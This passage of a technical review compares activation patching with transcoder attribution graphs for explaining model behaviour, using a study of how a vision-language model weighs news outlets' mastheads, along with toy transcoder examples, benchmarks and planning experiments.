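| GPT-OSS, 20B | none listed | yes |

Neither of Liao and Cao's models appears here. To graph the newspaper judgement, a researcher would have to train transcoders for all 28 MLPs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, or first repeat the masthead experiment on a model such as Gemma-3-4b-it. If they choose the second option, transcoders trained mostly on text may reconstruct image tokens poorly and may leave much of the masthead's path in error nodes.

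## How to check an attribution graph against the original model

Because its error terms guarantee the right output, an attribution graph can match the original model exactly and still describe the wrong steps.

For example, suppose the original model has a feature for Reuters' name, A, that activates a feature for reputable sources, B, and that B alone adds 4 units to the answer's log-odds. A graph that leaves out B and connects A directly to the answer can add the same 4 units. Removing A takes away 4 units in both the model and the graph, so it doesn't expose the mistake. The mistake shows up when B is removed, because the original model loses 4 units while the graph predicts no change.

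Error nodes can also cause wrong predictions. If the transcoder supplies only 3 of the 4 units, an error node supplies the other one. The graph treats that node as a constant, so it predicts that 1 unit will remain after the researcher removes A, although the original model loses all 4.

Only an intervention in the original model can reveal such mistakes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a scale from "the model contains this information" to "this explains the computation". Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

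### Scores that do not test the steps

The completeness and replacement scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. A graph that leaves out step B could still score a perfect 1 on both. Leaving out a step can even raise the replacement score, because shorter paths pass through fewer error nodes. The cross-layer transcoders' higher replacement score (0.61 against 0.37) could therefore be partly due to steps that their graph wrongly leaves out.

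Readable features are not proof either. Shi and colleagues cite a study of sparse autoencoders whose directions were kept close to their random starting values during training. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

A harder test is to run the full replacement model, without error terms and with attention free to change. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the replacement model agreed with the original on the next token about 50% of the time. To exclude trivial cases, they used only passages where the original model was right but gave its answer a probability below 80%, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The disagreements arose even though the transcoders' average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%.

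### Ablating features in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graphs correctly show how much individual features influence later ones. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. They applied each ablation over three layers, starting with the feature's own. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse.

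This is good evidence that the graphs identify connections that matter, but the test had three limits. It ignored the signs of effects, so it could not detect when a graph had the direction of an effect wrong. It held attention fixed. It also included directly connected features, which are nearly guaranteed to match when attention is fixed, so the correlation for longer chains alone may be lower.

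Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much each ablation changed the model's output distribution. A feature's total influence predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation, so activation is the weakest of the three as a basis for choosing features.

For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the residual stream at one token position in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects layer by layer. They added random directions, feature encoder vectors, or the effect of changing an earlier feature. The last is the most realistic, since a random direction may barely affect the model and the transcoder is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

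One layer later, the two responses pointed about 37 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). At that angle, even a response of the ideal length would have a squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, as a fraction of the true response's squared length. The measured error was about 0.4, so most of the error at this layer came from the difference in direction.

The errors grew with each additional layer. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes could become very different, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that layer normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a disturbance that makes the residual stream larger also increases the number that normalisation divides by, which dampens the disturbance. The local replacement model keeps that number fixed. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer ones on direction. They had a smaller error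 after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster.

A graph is therefore more reliable over a few layers than from one end of the model to the other. The route for the newspaper judgement is long, running from image tokens in the early layers to an answer after layer 28. Testing that route in short segments would be safer than ablating a masthead feature and comparing only the final log-odds.

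### What frozen attention hides

If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again, a language model will often continue with "Sally". Attention heads do this by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". When Ameisen and colleagues graphed such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but the graph didn't show that the heads attended to "Sally" because it followed a matching "Aunt".

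Because of the same gap, a graph can omit the most important part of a computation. They also gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They then searched manually and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

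This matters for the newspaper judgement because the instruction to consider only the evidence, which nearly closed the gap between outlets, might work by stopping attention heads from attending to the masthead. The graphs could then show a strong edge from the masthead without the instruction and a weak one with it, but not show that the instruction caused the difference.

Ablating the features that represent the instruction wouldn't reveal this either if attention stayed frozen, because any feature that acts only by redirecting attention would seem to do nothing. A researcher should therefore run each intervention twice, once with attention frozen, to test the graph's own edges, and once with attention allowed to change. If the masthead's effect returns only in the second run, the instruction works at least partly through attention.

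Several methods recover part of what is missing. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained "multitoken transcoders", whose features move between token positions. Each feature has its own weighted mixture of the layer's attention heads, so a researcher can see what information moves, and from where to where. Limiting each feature to one head generally meant that two to four times as many active features were needed for the same accuracy. This suggests that heads often act together, which fits the GPT-2 result above, where patching heads one at a time missed the route.

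Jermyn and colleagues also added features for attention outputs to attribution graphs. These features show the layer and position where attention acts, whereas an ordinary graph adds up all routes through attention. The researchers found this moderately useful, but less than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph.

Neither method explains why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain this by rebuilding attention patterns from pairs of features, one for the position that attends and one for the position it attends to. About a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They mostly handled repetition of the "Aunt Sally" kind, though sometimes in more abstract forms, such as repeated surnames. Their method could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active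 features.

### Features that are missing from the graph

A graph normally shows only active features, but a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer, which the model suppresses when it recognises a name. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active on at least one of the two.

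Similarly, the model might judge Reuters reliable partly because the name suppresses a feature for dubious sources. That feature would be missing from a graph of the Reuters page. Graphing the Enquirer page as well, and including every feature active on either page, would reveal it.

Error nodes may hide other steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This was probably because the transcoders had seen little similar text in training.

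### Why a cross-layer transcoder may skip steps

The paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training can reward a cross-layer transcoder for leaving out real steps. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand, so that they knew every step. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 or −1. XOR is true if its two inputs differ, and AND is true if both its parts are true. The first layer has four neurons:

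e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f equals 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h equals 1 if c and d differ. All the others are 0. The second layer has a single neuron that fires only if both pairs differ:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e + f + g + h | i |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 2 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 |
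| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained both types of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's values perfectly. The per-layer transcoder recovered the two steps. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features, and eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, then wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detected pairs that did not differ.

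According to the cross-layer graph, the inputs therefore determine i directly. An intervention shows that this is wrong. For the first input in the table, e and g are both 1. If a researcher sets e to 0 before the second layer reads it, the sum falls to 1 and i falls to 0, but the cross-layer graph predicts that i stays at 1.

Training favors the shortcut because extra decoders add little to the penalty. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The training penalty uses the length of all four vectors joined end to end, which is √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing to one layer with the same activation, would have a total length of 4. For weak activations, where the penalty is nearly proportional to length, the single feature's penalty is half that of the four features. For strong activations, the penalty levels off at 1 per feature, so the single feature's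 penalty is about a quarter as large, and another decoder adds almost nothing to it. Transcoders that keep only the k largest activations don't penalize extra decoders.

A lookup table needs a feature for each case in which the answer is true. Two pairs of inputs give four such cases, but ten pairs would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be impractical in larger models, which would force a transcoder to learn the intermediate steps.

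Another reader objected that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions, and wanted to see the cross-layer transcoder give wrong outputs on new inputs, such as values other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but pointed out that two methods of multiplying numbers can always give the same answer and still work differently. The intervention on e partly settles this disagreement because the wrong steps do lead to a wrong prediction there, although the prediction isn't about an ordinary input.

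Skipping the step doesn't matter for predicting this small network's output, because a single layer could compute the same function. But it would mislead someone who wants to know whether a model reasons in steps or has memorised the answers.

### Does this happen in language models?

The researchers looked for signs of skipping in two language models. In GPT-2 Small, they trained both types of transcoder under similar conditions. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers.

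The Gemma-2-2B experiment used existing transcoders and several dozen prompts, including memorised texts, prompts written for it and sentences from the internet. For each layer, it added up the positive edges to the most likely next token. The contribution grew steadily with depth when the transcoders were per-layer, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 when they were cross-layer.

The argument predicts both results, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder could also produce them. If later layers only amplify information from an early layer, one early feature should replace the whole chain. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers suggest blocking the transfer of information between layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the later layers only maintain the same feature, and fail if they compute something new from an intermediate result.

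One example is the MIT License, a standard software licence found in many code files. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". The two types of transcoder produced very different explanations of this prediction.

| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main features behind "sell" | One group for "sell" and related words, another for lists of present-tense verbs | A feature for "sell" and related words, and one for commas in this list |
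| What activates them | General features for grammar and legal text, plus some tokens specific to the licence | Mostly features in layers 0 and 1 that identify tokens or are always active |
| Explanation | General grammar with a memorised correction | Memorisation |

The researchers then tested the present-tense-verb features, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying the features' activations by −0.7 made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented, whose next word the model could not have memorised. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph.

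This is good evidence that the model has a general mechanism for verb forms and that changing it affects this prediction. It doesn't establish that the rest of the per-layer graph is correct. The researchers admit that there is no ground truth for the licence, and that the model may use a lookup table while the per-layer transcoders add intermediate steps that the model doesn't take. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the cross-layer method overall, but also suggests that different sparse models may break a mechanism down differently.

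To fix this, the researchers would first try penalising the length of each layer's decoder separately, so that a feature with four decoders is penalised as much as four features with one decoder each. One reader had already tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. That could be because the penalty levels off for strongly active features, so extra decoder length adds almost nothing to it, however the length is measured. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

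### A single layer can also mislead

Using per-layer transcoders doesn't remove the problem, because a transcoder can misrepresent the computation inside one layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two neurons per number are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly this solution. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on this list and output the whole answer. The original layer has no such feature, because it processes each number separately.

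The reason is again sparsity, since the faithful solution needs three active features for that list and the memorised one needs only one. Olah found that whether such memorised features form depends on how often the list is repeated and how strongly training rewards sparsity.

As a simplified example, suppose the memorised feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. For the list 1, 1, 1, it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. But if the first number changes to 0.5, the original layer gives 0.5, 1, 1, while the feature gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, because it wrongly makes the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

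This is another possible explanation for the licence result. A transcoder may memorise the MIT License because its training data contain many copies, whether or not the language model memorised it. Newspapers' mastheads, menus and copyright notices are also repetitive, so a researcher who trains transcoders to study the newspaper judgement should remove duplicates from the training data and be suspicious of features that respond only to one exact passage.

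Olah also tried a remedy during training. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's rewards the transcoder for responding to changes correctly as well as giving the right output:

extra loss = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating the full table would take a lot of compute, but it can be estimated with much less by using random directions. In the toy example, this method removed the memorised feature, although the features for the three repeated numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah presents all of this as preliminary. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, because some small entries in its Jacobian probably come from superposition rather than a real mechanism.

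### Do graphs predict the effects of interventions?

The most extensive recent test is in *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which trained per-layer transcoders for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. This model turns a written prompt into a picture in four steps, processing text and image tokens in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the activation of one feature rather than a whole picture.

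For each of 86 graphs, they ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time in the original model and compared the effect on each of the others with the graph's prediction. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, but individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. On two other image generators, the medians were 0.64 and 0.57.

Mazur and colleagues describe the result for image features as comparable to Ameisen and colleagues' 0.72. Their test was harder in one respect, because they let attention change in response to each ablation. The wide range shows that a good average doesn't guarantee that any particular graph matches the original model. Anyone who relies on a single graph, such as one for the Enquirer page, should measure this correlation for that graph.

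The graphs also left more unexplained for images than for text. Features accounted for 84% of the quantity to be explained in an average text graph but 46% in an average image graph, where error nodes accounted for another 30%. These figures come from an image generator and may not apply to a model that reads screenshots, but they are a reason to check the error nodes on image tokens first.

A more practical check is to test whether a graph helps a researcher choose better interventions than a simpler method would. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed an image feature for red, either alone or with three text features chosen in different ways. They tested eight prompts with 30 images each, and an annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

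| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| Red feature only | 56% | 0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23% | 76% |
| Plus the three most often active together with red | 77% | 22% |
| Plus three chosen from the graph | 82% | 14% |

For colour, the graph's advantage over choosing features that are active together with red was not statistically significant, though features chosen from the graph destroyed fewer objects. The advantage was larger on the other two generators, where a vision-language model judged the images. Among images that were originally red, features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82% and 66% of cases, compared with 63% and 41% for features active together with red. The experiment shows that graphs can help select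 features for steering. But Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activations by −80, far beyond anything the model normally produces, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model chooses a colour on its own.

Another experiment tested a prediction about two features acting together. In one graph, a text feature that was active on the word "dog" suppressed features for cats. On prompts that asked for a dog, reversing this text feature alone never produced a cat in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat. Doing both produced a cat in 13 images. This result fits the graph, but the combined experiment used weaker interventions, so it didn't isolate the effect of combining them.

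In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that features' downstream connections predict which of them will steer a language model's behaviour. This agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that a feature's influence through the graph predicts the effect of ablating it better than its activation does.

A similar comparison would work for the newspaper judgement. A researcher could choose ten features from the graph, ten that are most active on the masthead, and ten that differ most between the Reuters and Enquirer pages. They would write down the change in log-odds that the graph predicts for ablating each set, then ablate the sets on articles and outlets they had not used to build the graph. If the graph's features did no better than the other two sets, the graph would have added little to a simple ranking.

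## Choosing between the two methods, or combining them

Liao and Cao could look for the layers behind their model's judgement without training anything first. An attribution graph of the same page would have required transcoders for all 28 MLPs, but it might have shown intermediate steps that a layer curve can't.

| | Activation patching | Transcoder attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does this activation carry a difference that changes the answer? | Through which steps did this prompt lead to this answer? |
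| Model studied | The original | A substitute that matches the original on one prompt |
| Training needed first | None | Transcoders for every MLP |
| Main cost | One run per location and prompt pair | Training, then interpreting the features |
| Prompts | Many pairs, averaged | One at a time |
| Contrast pair | Required | Optional |
| Attention | Recomputed after the patch | Frozen |
| Resolution | Usually a layer, module or head | Single features |
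| Typical false positive | A patch that damages the model or activates a dormant pathway | A step that the transcoder takes and the original doesn't |
| Typical false negative | Anything the two prompts share, or a component with a backup | Anything that acts by redirecting attention, or sits in an error node |

A patch measures an effect in the original model, while an edge in a graph is only a prediction about that model until someone tests it by intervening there. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, for example, researchers showed a model a picture of Mars, suppressed its Mars features, activated its Earth features, and got Earth-related output. But they ran all their interventions with transcoders in place of the MLPs, so the results test the graph only against the modified model.

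Patching results are easy to average over several articles. Graphs are harder to average because different prompts activate different features. But a graph includes the steps that a contrast pair hides, such as recognizing that the text is a news article, and these steps may make up most of the graph.

Patching also lets later attention heads respond to the change, whereas a graph holds them fixed. But a graph breaks the computation down into individual features, which patching rarely does.

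The two methods fail in different ways, so each can reveal some of the other's mistakes. A graph can show an edge from each of two components that compensate for each other, and patching an instruction's tokens can reveal an effect that works by redirecting attention.

### What each method costs

Liao and Cao's sweep covered 28 layers at one position for six articles, which required 168 patched runs. The donor and recipient runs add 12 more. Even at five seconds each, the 180 runs would take 15 minutes on their single graphics card.

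*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* gives the closest published figures for the resources needed to make a graph. It used Gemma-3-4b-it, which has 34 layers and about four billion parameters. The table applies those figures to 12 graphs, one for each combination of six articles and two outlets.

| Step | GPU-hours (H100) |
|---|---|
| Train a transcoder for every layer (eight processors for about 60 hours) | 480 |
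| Compute 12 graphs at 20 minutes each | 4 |
| Find the inputs that activate the features, about 20 hours per graph | up to 240 |

The last figure would be lower in practice, because graphs of similar pages share many features. The table also leaves out the time people spend grouping the features by hand.

Cross-layer transcoders can take much more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100-hours for two million features on a two-billion-parameter model, and 3,844 for five million features on a nine-billion-parameter model with three times as much training text.

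Transcoders only have to be trained once for each model, though, and where they already exist, graphs become practical. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used published transcoders to study five models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and reported that their experiments took about one day of computing on a single large GPU.

Patching also takes a lot of compute when the units are small. In *MIB*, a benchmark of localisation methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested exact patching of every connection between components. Of the four language models in their main comparison, they managed this only on the two smallest, which have about 0.1 and 0.5 billion parameters.

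### The case for starting with each

Patching first makes sense when a researcher already knows which difference matters. Patching works on the original model and doesn't depend on whether a dictionary contains suitable features, which is why Liao and Cao used it when their feature search was inconclusive. Starting with patching also makes a later graph easier to check, because the researcher knows which layers and positions the graph has to account for and how large an effect it should predict.

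The argument for starting with graphs is that patching can only test differences that somebody thought to create. Dunefsky and colleagues picked a GPT-2 Small feature at random and tried to work out what it responds to without reading any text that activates it. They traced its inputs to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most did include citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Few people would have thought to write a contrast pair for such citations in advance.

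Patching suits the study of source credibility because the difference to test is obvious from the start. If someone wants to know why a model gave an unexpected answer and has no hypothesis, an attribution graph is the better first step, provided transcoders exist for that model.

### The greater-than task in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small tends to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien used patching to find out how it does this. They traced much of the behaviour to MLP 10, where neurons together raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

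Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same task with per-layer transcoders. For a single prompt, they traced attributions from features in MLP 10 back through attention head 1 of layer 9 to features in earlier layers, which agrees with the patching study. They then ran all 100 prompts for the years 1700 to 1799 and ranked the features and neurons of MLP 10 by how much their activations varied. Keeping only the top few features preserved most of the model's performance, but matching that performance with neurons required keeping many more of them.

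The features did better than the neurons until the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally and made performance drop sharply. Ranking by variance can evidently pick units that hurt performance. It may also have put the neurons at a disadvantage, since a neuron can vary a lot without affecting the answer much.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives a third account. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and built a graph for one prompt about a war that began in 1711. It then measured how the most influential features affected the logit of each possible end year, for start years across the century.

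Some of these features behaved roughly as the earlier work would suggest, promoting later years and suppressing earlier ones. Others did not:

- The feature with the largest effect on the answer "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. It would promote 62 even after 1790.
- One feature affected the logits only when the start year was 11, and another only when it was between 6 and 14.
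- One favoured even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrast such as "pros and cons".
- One of the 14 most influential features favoured small numbers, which works against the right answer.

All three accounts include units that favour later years over earlier ones. The first two also agree on MLP 10. Goodfire's graph can't confirm or contradict that, because its features write to several layers. The leading feature for "18", for instance, reads from layer 8 and can write to every layer after it.

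The accounts differ on whether the model makes a general comparison or relies on many special cases. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and suspects that combining several prompts would remove some of the odd ones. The narrow features could also be lookup-table shortcuts that cross-layer training can reward. Goodfire reports no interventions on them, so we don't know how many the original model depends on. The location seems well supported, but the list of features depends on the dictionary and on the prompts used to choose them.

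### Planning ahead in Qwen-3

To study whether language models plan, Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs to find candidate features, then tested those features with interventions. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation caused it to produce a particular word later (forward planning) and also shaped the words leading up to that word so that they fit (backward planning).

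The simplest test was the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model must already represent "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, the graph contained features for "accountant", which activated features for saying "an". These planning features contributed only a small share of the graph's total influence, probably because much of the rest came from features that promote either article, "a" or "an".

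The researchers then wrote a rule for identifying planning features automatically and changed those features in each model. They set the features to zero where the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing made "an" less likely and boosting made it much more likely, while the probability of the common article "a" hardly changed. Boosting random features didn't help. The method also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which often fail at the task, so these models seem to have an incomplete version of the same mechanism.

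A further experiment tested whether the planning features act through the features for saying "an". If they do, the planning features should have less effect when all other features are held fixed, and their effect did fall by a lot. This is good evidence for an intermediate step that was found in the graph and that a simple contrast between "a" and "an" prompts would not have revealed.

Rhyming couplets gave a more mixed result. The graphs suggested that larger models represent the sound of the rhyme at the end of the first line and retrieve it near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen showed that these sound features control the rhyme by replacing them with features from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while they normally rhyme about 60% of the time.

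But if the models had also planned the line around the new rhyme, the new words leading up to it should have made that rhyme easier to reach than the original words did. With the features still altered, the models reached the new rhyme about equally often after either set of words. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models did little backward planning. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found a "rabbit" feature that controlled both the rhyming word and the words before it. Both findings may be right, because the two studies used different models.

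The rhyme features would appear in a graph whether or not the model planned the rest of the line, so only the intervention could show whether it did.

### Patching features, or tracing neurons

A researcher can also patch the features of a sparse autoencoder, which gives finer resolution than patching whole vectors and doesn't require a dictionary for every layer. For a chosen set of features, the patch is

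h_patched = h_recipient + Σ (z_donor,i − z_recipient,i) d_i

where z_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is its direction. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays as it was in the recipient. Liao and Cao's autoencoder allows 32 active features per vector, so a donor and a recipient can differ in at most 64. Patching each of these separately for six articles would take no more than 384 runs.

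Marks and colleagues extended this idea to whole circuits, in what they call sparse feature circuits. They estimate the effect of patching each autoencoder feature with integrated gradients, then keep the features with the largest estimates. To test the result, they set everything outside the circuit to its average and calculate

score = [readout(circuit) − readout(everything ablated)] / [readout(full model) − readout(everything ablated)]

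A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Researchers usually call this score faithfulness, although it measures only the output. A second test removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, and its ideal score is 0.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether a dictionary is necessary. They ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The parents" (to be completed with "are") and "The parent" (with "is"). Earlier comparisons had treated each dimension of an MLP's output as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

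They also replaced integrated gradients with a method that holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed, much as an attribution graph does, and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, about as good as those of autoencoder features. The method also worked well without contrast pairs, comparing each activation with zero instead of with its value on the other prompt.

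They then traced how a chat version of the model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. These groups matched the steps that Anthropic's researchers had found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

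This agreement between models and units is encouraging, but choosing 23 readable neurons out of 257 makes it as easy to arrive at a plausible explanation that may be wrong as grouping features does. A small circuit also isn't necessarily readable. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and reproducing 80% of the model's preference in the grammar task took about 100,000 connections.

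### What the MIB benchmark found

MIB compares units more directly. In one test, Mueller and colleagues assumed that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first finding the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. They transferred selected units from a question with a different answer and counted how often the output changed as this assumption implies. They did the same for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The table gives the percentage success rates, averaged over layers.

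| Units transferred | Position, Gemma 2 2B | Position, Llama 3.1 8B | Letter, Gemma | Letter, Llama | Carried 1, Gemma | Carried 1, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions fitted to the concept | 76 | 74 | 88 | 88 | 31 | 54 |
| Ordinary dimensions of the vector | 63 | 69 | 82 | 85 | 33 | 47 |
| Principal components | 64 | 72 | 78 | 84 | 32 | 37 |
| Autoencoder features | 54 | 55 | 70 | 74 | 32 | 38 |

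Autoencoder features did worst on the multiple-choice questions and no better than ordinary dimensions on addition. Someone who already knows which concept to look for should therefore fit a direction to it, and check on new examples that the direction doesn't work through a dormant pathway. The benchmark is weaker evidence about discovering unknown steps, because every method in the table had the concept as a target. This test also included no transcoders, so it provides no direct evidence about attribution graphs.

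Another part of MIB compared ways of finding circuits. Its score measures how far a circuit's preference is from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best. On the name task, exact patching of single connections scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. In Qwen, integrated gradients scored 0.02 or less and random circuits scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly there because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which can miss their joint effects.

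*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team improved its circuits by averaging the scores from several methods. Another resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. The second method would suit the newspaper study, because chance could easily affect results from only six articles.

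### A recommended order of work

For a judgement such as source credibility, I would suggest this order, stopping as soon as the question has an answer.

1. **Measure the behaviour.** Try several wordings of the question and choose outlet pairs with a large gap and the same layout. Set some outlets and articles aside for testing.
2. **Patch whole vectors.** Sweep the last position, then all the image positions together, in both directions. If the question is only which layers matter, stop here.
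3. **Separate attention from MLPs.** Patch their outputs one layer at a time at the last position. Patch promising heads in groups, in case they back each other up. For one pair of outlets, steps 2 and 3 take about 1,000 runs, or an hour and a half at five seconds each.
4. **Fit a direction to the outlet.** Do this at a layer where the transfer is high, and test it on the outlets set aside. Then patch the same direction between well-sourced and badly sourced articles to see whether outlet and evidence share it.
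5. **Trace neurons.** This requires no new dictionary, and a first pass over two outlets and six articles takes only 12 forward and backward passes. Arora and colleagues tested text models, so check a sample of the results on image tokens with exact patches.
6. **Build graphs if the steps are still unclear.** Use a model with published transcoders if it shows the same masthead effect, and otherwise budget for training. Graph both pages of a pair. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a graph can start from any direction in the model's activations, so it could explain the direction from step 4 as well as the final log-odds.
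7. **Test the proposed steps in the original model.** Write down the predicted change in log-odds before intervening. Let attention respond, compare with random features of similar strength, and use the outlets and articles set aside in step 1.

With no hypothesis and a ready set of transcoders, begin at step 6 and use the graph to decide which contrast pairs to write.

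## The inconclusive feature search in the credibility study

Liao and Cao also looked for the features behind the masthead effect. They found features that track an outlet's reputation and shift the answer when amplified. But when they looked for the features that make the outlet outweigh the evidence, they called the search inconclusive, on the grounds that credibility is distributed across the features of layer 20.

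### The autoencoder and its data

The autoencoder in the credibility study has 28,672 features and was trained on the last token's residual stream after layer 20. It leaves 2.5% of the variance in those vectors unexplained.

Liao and Cao don't state what data they trained the autoencoder on, which makes the 2.5% hard to interpret. Autoencoders usually learn from a large and varied sample. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained each of theirs on 500 million tokens of web text in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The image sets that Liao and Cao list contain 1,221 pictures in total. If the autoencoder learned only from the last-position vectors of those pictures, it had more than 20 features per picture and could have reached a low error by memorising individual pictures.

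A low error is also weak evidence about any particular feature. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), an autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance in a vector, but the fifteen features the researchers had interpreted explained only 30.7%. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of two versions, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active, as Liao and Cao's does, recovered 43%.

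### A perfect fit that shows little

Liao and Cao then predicted the log-odds readout from the activations of all the features together. The fit had an R² of 1.0, so it accounted for all the variation in the readout. But a linear fit with more predictors than data points can usually match any set of numbers. Suppose there are two pages and three features, with activations of (1, 0, 2) on one page and (0, 1, 1) on the other. Giving the features weights of a, b and 0 then produces scores of a and b for the two pages, whatever a and b are.

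The largest of Liao and Cao's image sets has 396 pages, far fewer than the 28,672 features, so the fit would probably have been just as good with the readouts shuffled among the pages. They acknowledge that such a fit is expected and treat it only as a sanity check. A real test would be to predict the readout for an outlet left out of the fit, as they did with their probe.

### Two features that follow the outlets

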